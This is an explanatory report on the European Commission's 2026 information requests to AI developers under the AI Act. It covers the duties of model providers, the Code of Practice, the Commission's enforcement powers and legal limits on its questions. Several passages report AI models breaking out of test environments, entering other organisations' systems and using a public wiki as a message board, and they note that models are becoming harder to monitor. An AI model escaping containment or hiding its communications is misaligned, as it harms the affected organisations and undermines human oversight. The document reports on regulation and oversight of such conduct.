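# The European Commission's information requests to AI developers under the AI Act

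## What rules for AI models do the requests enforce?

In late August 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, wrote to more than 30 AI companies with questions about their models. The letters were its first use of new enforcement powers under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), such a request is a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, which can end in a fine.

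The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages over several years. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from banned uses such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as exam marking and credit decisions, to uses with minimal or no risk.

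The August letters enforce Chapter V of the Act, which instead covers models, the trained components that companies build into such products. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the chapter's obligations apply to a model whatever anyone later does with it.

### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on a large amount of data. Large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, are the typical example.

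That definition still leaves room for argument, so in July 2025 the Commission added a numerical threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold is for training compute, measured in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. According to the summary in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 of these operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the definition differently should expect to have to defend its reading.

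The provider of a model is the company or other body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, whether for payment or free of charge. Article 2 covers providers "established or located within the Union or in a third country", so American and Chinese developers fall under the same rules as French ones once they offer a model in the EU. That wording still appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the July 2026 amendments to the Act. A company that offers its model to Europeans only as part of its own chatbot has generally placed the model on the market too. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model (trains it further for its own purposes) may become the provider of a new model, but its Article 53 duties should then extend only to the changes it made.

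Developers of some models have extra duties because those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The term means risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

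A model can enter this category in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which place it in the category, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. The Commission estimates in its questions and answers that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. Under Article 51, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's measured capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can operate.

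The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a type of secondary law that does not need a full new legislative procedure. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the threshold. The August letters put additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk, a category that once covered the models of a handful of companies and will cover many more if the threshold stays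 the same while training runs grow.

### What providers must do

Article 53 sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation of the model and hand it to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory arm for AI) or to national authorities on request;
- give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
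- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model.

Providers of models with systemic risk must meet four further demands under Article 55:

- evaluate the model through testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53 if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that safeguards become harder to apply once anyone can download a model, so providers may need to assess and reduce the risks before release.

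Much of what the Act requires is documentation that providers should already have. For example, companies must prepare technical documentation for recent models whether or not a regulator asks for it, so a company that cannot produce it may be in breach of the Act before anyone examines the model.

### The Code of Practice

The duties leave open questions such as how thorough a risk assessment must be and what belongs in a copyright policy. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to answer them. Independent experts wrote it in a process involving around 1,000 stakeholders. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55.

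The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers who sign and follow it will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those who prove compliance in other ways. The AI Office may consider a provider's adherence to the Code when monitoring the company, and the Commission may do so when setting a fine.

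However, the Commission does not have to assume that the Code's signatories comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, notes that such codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's option of formally approving the Code by an implementing act, which would have given the Code general validity across the EU.

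Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The list on the Commission's website has since changed from 28 names in one version to 21 in a later one, which omits eight of the less familiar names and adds AI Studio Delta. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear in both versions.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* that the Code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach". TechInformed noted at the time that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba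 appears on the later versions.

Staying out of the Code does not exempt these companies from the Act. Meta has the same obligations as OpenAI, and xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets those on transparency and copyright. But these companies have more work to do when they answer a regulator. A signatory can point to the Code, which the Commission has already accepted as adequate, while a company outside it must explain its own method and persuade the Commission that the method is good enough.

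### When the rules apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for AI systems in listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI systems in regulated products |

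For a year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the Act, calls this an adjustment period. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision that year as very cooperative. The first letters went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the period ended. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler takes them as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have used the year to prepare. He says they should have checked whether their models meet the criteria, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

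Developers have more time to make older models comply. A company that released one model in the spring of 2025 and another in October 2025 has until August 2027 to make the first comply, but the second had to comply from the day of its release. Because most developers replace their models every few months, the extension probably covers few of the models that now worry regulators. It could still matter for questions about training data, which may concern models that a company built years ago.

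The last two dates in the table often cause confusion because the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026 but not its rules for general-purpose models. It did so through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's new powers took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists all the amendments, and none of them changes Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's power to enforce them, or their dates of application.

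The lawmakers' reasons for the delay help explain the difference. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those systems. These problems have little effect on the model rules, because providers have had the Code since July 2025 and the Commission, which supervises them, could set up an office without waiting for 27 governments.

### Who enforces them

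Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Under the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, any mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission, so a letter from the Office is a letter from the Commission.

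The case for a single supervisor is that one model can underlie thousands of products in every member state, and its risks do not depend on the country where it is used. If national authorities were in charge, up to 27 of them could examine the same model and reach different conclusions. A provider must still give national authorities its technical documentation on request, but they cannot enforce Chapter V against it.

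The AI Office and national authorities divide the supervision of AI systems. The AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If an unrelated software firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI as the model's provider, while a national authority supervises the firm as the tool's provider.

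Besides requesting information, the Commission can obtain access to models for evaluation, order providers to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office can get technical advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model and want to report its provider, so it doesn't have to rely only on what providers choose to tell it.

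The Commission has done similar work under the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks of their services and to undergo audits. The DSA gives the Commission a separate power to request information, and the Commission may use what it learns under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

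## What has the Commission asked, and of whom?

In its August letters, the Commission asked about safety, security, transparency and copyright. In the autumn, it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The Commission has not published any of these letters. Outsiders know their contents only from officials' statements, press reports and Mätzler's article.

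| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 26 August | Commissioner Henna Virkkunen describes them in an interview |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms them publicly |
| 11 September | A spokesperson says the Commission can recall models in extreme cases |
| 9 October | Virkkunen says that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies have received requests |
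| By 24 November | The press reports further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 25 November | The Commission describes its questions about the incidents |
| 4 December | The press reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies |

### The August letters

The Commission was receiving information informally before its enforcement powers took effect. At the end of July, EU officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, and that both would send more information. One official said the Commission would see "if we need to follow up more formally", according to a news report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext.

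The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", although Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. They became public two days later, when Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, spoke to the news site Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she wanted to be sure that developers protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to stop humans or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they take account of outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. Separately, it had asked companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

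The letters went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, noted that they came after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The incidents may well have made the safety questions more urgent, but they cannot explain the questions about copyright. The Commission had only just gained the power to send such letters, so it would probably have used that power around then anyway.

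On 1 September the Commission publicly confirmed that it had questioned dozens of companies. Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make sure companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the requests had two strands. The first "concerns safety and security", particularly of the most advanced models, and the second "focuses more on copyright and transparency issues". The news agency Agence Europe reported his words, which are quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

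Regnier spoke more sharply at the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission had then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

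Regnier was listing powers the AI Act already gives the Commission, though German coverage treated this as a threat to recall models. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not announce a measure against either company, and he said the Commission was in close contact with both. He also declined to say when OpenAI's incident report had arrived, which matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

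### How many companies received questions

Journalists agree on the figure of "more than 30" but disagree about what it refers to. Euractiv used it for the companies that received copyright questions. A Reuters report of 9 October, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), used it for companies questioned about safety and security. The report added that the Commission asked about transparency and copyright later. Other reports give it as the total for both strands of questioning.

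The figure is most likely the total. If so, all or nearly all of the companies received questions about transparency and copyright, and a smaller number also received questions about safety and security. This fits Article 55, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and Mätzler's account of additional questions for those providers.

The Reuters version is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Virkkunen described the copyright questions on 26 August, two days after the date of the first letters, so the Commission cannot have waited long to send them. It may have sent more copyright questions later, but no other report mentions this. The Reuters report also gives the maximum fine as 7 percent of turnover instead of 3 percent.

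The Commission has not given an exact number or said how many companies received each set of questions.

### How the Commission chose the companies

In August, Virkkunen said that on copyright, the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright compliance. She said the request did not concern all providers because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Regnier later said that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

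The August letters were therefore mostly meant to fill gaps in what the AI Office knew. A company could receive one because it had ignored an earlier email, even if the Commission did not suspect it of anything dangerous. A company that received no letter could not assume the Commission was satisfied with its conduct. A missing training-data summary is more serious because it may itself be a breach, unless all the company's models are old enough to qualify for the 2027 deadline.

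The Commission did not name any recipients in August or September, and nothing it said at the time supports the claim on some websites that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the August letters. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not receive requests. Both had briefed the Commission in July, and Regnier confirmed in September that it was in close contact with them, so they appear to be the kind of company that the Commission left out. This is not certain, because Virkkunen confirmed in August that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, and Regnier did not rule out exceptions. On 13 September, Cornelißen noted that the Commission had still not said whether either company had received a formal request.

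Chinese developers are the other group that the Commission has identified. Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that it had requested information from Chinese companies, but she did not say which ones. She said that the most capable models came from the United States and China. Chinese companies fit the selection criteria well. Some build advanced models, but none was on the first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, so they probably had less regular contact with the AI Office than the American companies that signed.

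### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 October, in an interview with the German news agency dpa and other European agencies. Reports appeared the same afternoon, including *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on the German web portal freenet. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she said the Commission had demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. She also saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough.

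On the same day, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. The European Commission had called it to discuss incidents of loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered three topics, beginning with security and whether developers run their models in environments they cannot escape.

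In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen again listed the subjects of the requests as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She did not name the two companies this time, but a press report published that morning did. According to Constantin's summary of the report, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient.

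If that account is right, it explains why the Commission might have left the two companies out in August but formally questioned them by early October. Informal cooperation could spare a company a formal request only while the AI Office was satisfied with what it received. The Commission has not publicly confirmed that it found the documents insufficient.

The same report, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. The word was fair in its everyday sense, since officials were collecting information about specific events. But the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which can end in a fine, and readers could easily have concluded that it had.

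### One round of questions or two

A second set of questions became public in November, when the journalist Maximilian Henning reported on the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had requested additional information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised his report on 24 November. According to a Commission spokesperson, the questions concerned how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

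The Commission confirmed most of this the next day. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that, since the special meeting on 9 October, panel members had contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about "all instances in which models breached containment", whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

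The Commission has never said how many requests it sent to the two companies. But its own statements point to two rounds:

- **Timing:** Virkkunen said on 9 October that the Commission had already requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel contributed its questions after that date, so they must have reached the companies later.
- **Subject:** In October, Virkkunen described the requests in the same terms as the August safety questions, namely security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The questions described in November are about particular incidents and what the companies did afterwards.

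Henning's description of the second set as "additional" information also fits this reading. It remains unclear whether the AI Office sent each company a separate formal request or added questions to one that was still open.

The date of the second round is also uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission sent its requests in October and wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. That description closely matches the second set of questions. If the date also refers to that set, the AI Office sent it within about three weeks of the panel's special meeting. But the article treats the autumn requests as one event, so October may be the date of the first round.

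In the second round, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every breach of containment, which required them to disclose any incidents they had not yet made public as well as the known cases. It could then compare their answers with the incident reports the companies had already filed.

### Where things stood in early December

In November, the AI Office briefed its advisory bodies on the work but published little of what it said. It reported on its enforcement activities to the Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. A week later, it updated the Scientific Panel on its first enforcement actions.

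On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It cited people familiar with the matter, who said proceedings could open before the end of the month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment, according to Stanciuc.

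The spokesperson's reply is consistent with the report, because it describes the formal steps the Commission had taken by then, while Bloomberg's sources described a decision still to come. The sources may be right about the preparations but wrong about the timing, or the Commission may change its mind after reading the companies' replies. By 6 December it had not announced proceedings against either company.

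Much less is public about the other recipients. Virkkunen said on 9 October that she was assessing the responses to the August requests, so at least some companies had answered within about six and a half weeks. The Commission has not disclosed the deadlines it set or how many companies missed them. It also has not published any replies or said whether the companies that lacked a training-data summary in August have since produced one.

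## What lets the Commission ask, and must a company answer?

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information from model developers. A company that receives such a request must answer it, and Article 101 allows a fine for not replying or for giving a false or incomplete reply. But the Commission titled its August letters "Simple request for information", and in other EU laws that term means a request a company may leave unanswered. It is not settled whether the title makes answering these letters optional.

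### What the Commission may request

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as a model's technical description or risk assessment records. It can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess the provider's compliance, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*.

The necessity condition applies only to the additional information. The Commission does not have to explain why it wants the technical documentation, because providers must keep it so that they can hand it over. The Commission needs a better justification to ask for more, such as internal messages about the decision to release a model.

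Article 91 lets the Commission question a company to check compliance, even if it suspects no breach. That is how it could write to more than 30 companies at once without accusing any of them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules, confirms that the Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date those rules entered into force, which was two weeks before the first letters.

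Before sending a request, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" with the provider, but a company cannot insist on one. A dialogue can save both sides work, since the company can explain which records exist and the Office can then narrow its questions. The AI Office's informal contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer may have served a similar purpose, but the Commission has not described them as a structured dialogue.

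Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period. If a company committed a one-off breach in September 2026, the Commission could normally fine it until September 2031. If the Commission sent a request about the breach in November 2026, the deadline would move to November 2031. Further steps could extend it again, but not beyond September 2036, unless a court case suspends the period.

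The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information. The panel must give reasons, and the information must be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's own tasks. The Commission then decides whether to send the request.

The panel may have played a less formal part in the autumn requests. Its members contributed questions to the letters for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission has not said that the panel asked for a request under this procedure. If it did not, each question had to be necessary for assessing compliance. A question about how many incidents a company has had easily meets that test, but it is harder to justify the question, reported by Uuk, about whether new frontier models in general are becoming more difficult to monitor. The Commission could still defend that question by pointing out that a provider must assess the risks of its own models, and that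 a model nobody can monitor properly is a risk.

### What a letter must contain

The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of every request, specify the information it wants, and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for a reply. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider all the interests concerned when it sets a deadline. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether a delay would harm its investigation.

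Companies normally have to reply digitally and sign with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The Commission treats a document as not received if it cannot open the file, finds malware in it or cannot verify the signature. It must then tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, so a technical fault alone should not lead to a fine.

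### Who has to reply

The provider or its representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, the people who can legally act on its behalf must do this. Lawyers may answer for a client, but the client remains "fully responsible" for any errors or omissions and cannot escape a fine by showing that its lawyers made the mistake.

Article 54 of the Act requires providers based outside the EU to appoint, in writing, an authorised representative inside the EU before they place a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must also give it the information needed to show compliance. The Office can address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, which is useful if a Chinese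 or American developer has no European office.

The representative works for the provider but also has a duty to the regulator. If it believes the provider is breaching the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, offers representation, so he has a commercial interest in advising companies to appoint a representative, but the legal duty is clear without his advice. The fines in Article 101 apply only to providers, so the developer risks being fined if its representative answers badly.

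The AI Office cannot use Article 91 to question a cloud company, an outside evaluator or a business whose systems a model has broken into, unless that organisation is itself a model provider and the questions concern its own compliance. Article 67 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, goes further by letting the Commission question other businesses and professionals who may know about a suspected infringement, including a platform's auditors.

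The AI Office also has fewer ways to check a provider's account. The law firm Orrick (2024) points out that the Act gives the Commission no direct power to interview people, take statements or inspect premises when it supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can test the model under Article 92, but a test may not reveal what managers knew in July or why they delayed a report. It depends heavily on the company's written answers for those facts, unless a whistleblower comes forward.

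### The fine for a bad answer

The Commission can fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91 or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, the same as for a breach of the provider's main duties, such as assessing systemic risks.

To fine a company, the Commission has to show that the company acted "intentionally or negligently", but not that anyone lied. Leaving an incident out of a reply because nobody checked the security team's records could be negligent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

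Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a misleading reply as for the breach it conceals, and the Commission could try to punish both. A company with something serious to hide therefore has less reason to risk a misleading reply than it might if the maximum for bad answers were much lower. But the Commission must set a fine in proportion to the gravity and duration of the infringement, so it would be hard to justify the maximum for a minor omission.

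The Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed without a fine if it discovers that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### How other requests work

The DSA separates simple requests from requests by decision. The Commission can fine a company for a bad answer to a simple request, but not for failing to reply. To compel an answer, it adopts a formal decision, which allows it to fine the company for not replying. The decision must mention the company's right to have it reviewed by the Court of Justice.

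Prighter's text of Article 74 of the DSA caps fines for bad answers at 1 percent of annual income or turnover, compared with 6 percent for breaches of the DSA's main duties. Under Article 76, the Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover to compel an answer that it has requested by decision.

Since July 2026, the AI Act has contained a similar distinction, but only for AI systems. The amending regulation added Article 75a, which allows the AI Office to seek information about systems "by simple request or by decision". A simple request must state that "there is no obligation to provide the information requested", but that any voluntary reply must be correct and not misleading.

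This regime covers the systems that the AI Office supervises itself, which include those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission is still completing the procedural rules for it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft on 12 October, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the final version before the end of the year.

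| | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate simple requests and decisions? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for not answering | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million, after a decision only | 1%, after a decision only |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million | 1% |
| Daily penalties for not answering | No clear power | Up to 5% of daily income or turnover, after a decision only | Up to 5% of daily turnover, after a decision only |

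*For companies other than small and medium-sized ones, the higher of the percentage and the fixed amount generally applies under the AI Act. For small mid-cap companies, the lower amount applies under the rules for systems.*

The AI Office can therefore question the same company under two sets of rules. If it asks OpenAI about ChatGPT as a product, it can send a request that OpenAI is free to ignore. Questions about the model behind ChatGPT fall under Article 91, which does not mention that option.

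Article 101 mentions a daily penalty, or "periodic penalty payment", when it describes how to fix the amount of a fine, and the implementing regulation repeats the term. But neither text expressly gives the Commission the power to impose such a payment on a model provider, or sets a maximum. EU law generally requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, so the mention is probably a drafting leftover. The Commission therefore seems able to fine a provider for not answering, but not to impose a daily penalty until it does.

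### What "simple request" could mean

The August letters concerned the duties of model providers, so their legal basis is almost certainly Article 91, which does not mention simple requests. Euractiv's report on the letters added to the confusion. It said that companies are legally obliged to provide information the Commission formally requests, but also that an unanswered request can lead to a second one, after which a company risks a fine for not replying.

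One explanation is that the letters are fully binding and "simple" is only a title. Article 101 supports this, because it allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and does not require a formal decision first. The July amendments also support it, because they added the distinction between simple requests and decisions to the rules on AI systems but not to Article 91. If this explanation is right, the second request that Euractiv describes is a courtesy, or a way to build a stronger case before imposing a fine.

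The Commission may also be voluntarily following the two steps it knows from the DSA and competition law. Answering the August letters would then be voluntary, and a company could be punished for silence only after a later decision. Article 91 itself gives some support for this reading. It requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not of fines for silence, which is almost exactly what the DSA requires for a simple request. The Commission's implementing regulation also refers to a "decision" when the Commission demands access to a model, but only to "requests" when it seeks information.

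Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", but this phrase may settle only who answers on the company's behalf, not whether the company must answer. The DSA uses nearly the same words for both simple requests and decisions, yet it does not allow a fine for ignoring a simple request.

The explanation that the letters are binding is stronger, mainly because Article 101 is explicit about fines. But the Commission would take a risk by fining a company for ignoring a letter with this title, because the company could argue that it reasonably read the letter as voluntary and so was not negligent. A second request that clearly demanded an answer would remove that defence, which may be why Euractiv's account includes one.

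The unpublished letters could resolve much of this, since each must state its legal basis and may include a warning about failing to reply. A court could also settle the question if a company challenged a request. EU courts look at a measure's legal effect, not its title, and allow a challenge only if the measure changes the company's legal position. A company normally has two months and ten days to bring a case. If the August letters were binding, the deadline for challenging them passed in early November.

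The only uncertainty for a company is whether it may leave the Commission's letter unanswered. If it replies, the reply must be accurate under any of these interpretations. Even if the request was voluntary, leaving out difficult facts would be unwise, because Article 101 allows fines for incomplete information.

### Limits on the Commission's questions

No court has yet published a judgment on a request under Article 91. The best guide is competition law, under which the Commission has questioned companies for decades and companies have repeatedly challenged it in court. Orrick recommends that AI developers learn from those cases. The cases concern other laws, but many of their principles come from fundamental rights that bind the Commission whatever law it is enforcing.

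#### Admitting an infringement

The Court of Justice dealt with self-incrimination in *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The Commission was investigating a suspected cartel among plastics producers and had adopted a decision ordering the French chemicals company Orkem to answer questions. Orkem argued that it could not be forced to give evidence against itself.

The Court accepted only part of this argument. It held that a company must supply facts and existing documents even if the Commission can use them to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not compel answers that would amount to admitting the infringement, because it must prove the infringement itself. The Court upheld questions about the circumstances of producers' meetings and annulled some that pressed Orkem to acknowledge the purpose of its actions or its part in fixing prices and quotas.

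This ruling probably applies almost in full to the AI Act, since it rests on the general right of defence and a breach of the Act can also lead to a large fine. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for the date of each breach of containment, the logs and the names of the affected organisations. It could also ask a neutral question about how the company assessed the risk, but it could not force the company to answer one like "Why did you fail to assess this risk properly?", which assumes the infringement.

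However, the protection applies when the Commission compels an answer, so a company that makes an admission in reply to an optional request has a much weaker complaint. The title of the August letters could therefore work against the recipients. If the letters were voluntary, companies that replied had less protection for what they wrote, although they were freer to stay silent.

#### Explaining the purpose

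*HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016) concerned the reasons the Commission must give for a request. During a cartel investigation, the Commission had ordered the German cement maker to answer a very long, detailed questionnaire. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the order, but the Court of Justice annulled it because the Commission had described its suspicions too briefly and vaguely.

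Timing was important to the result. The Commission sent the questionnaire more than two years after its first inspections, when it had already collected a great deal of information and opened proceedings, so it should have been able to explain more precisely what it suspected. The Court accepted that the Commission can be less specific at the start of an investigation.

The ruling applies in part to requests under the AI Act. Article 91 also requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request, which a company needs to know to judge whether a question is necessary. But competition requests usually follow a suspicion, while the AI Office may request information just to check compliance. For the August letters, it was probably enough to identify the duties concerned and explain why the answers would help assess compliance with them. The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may need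 more precise reasons, because the Commission already had incident reports and earlier replies. If it opens proceedings and then sends another broad questionnaire, the situation will resemble HeidelbergCement even more closely.

#### Asking for large numbers of documents

The General Court considered how broad the Commission's requests can be in two judgments of May 2023, both called *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission*. In investigations of Facebook's use of data and its Marketplace service, the Commission had ordered Meta to hand over internal documents containing particular search terms. Meta objected that the searches would return many irrelevant documents, including some with private information about employees and others.

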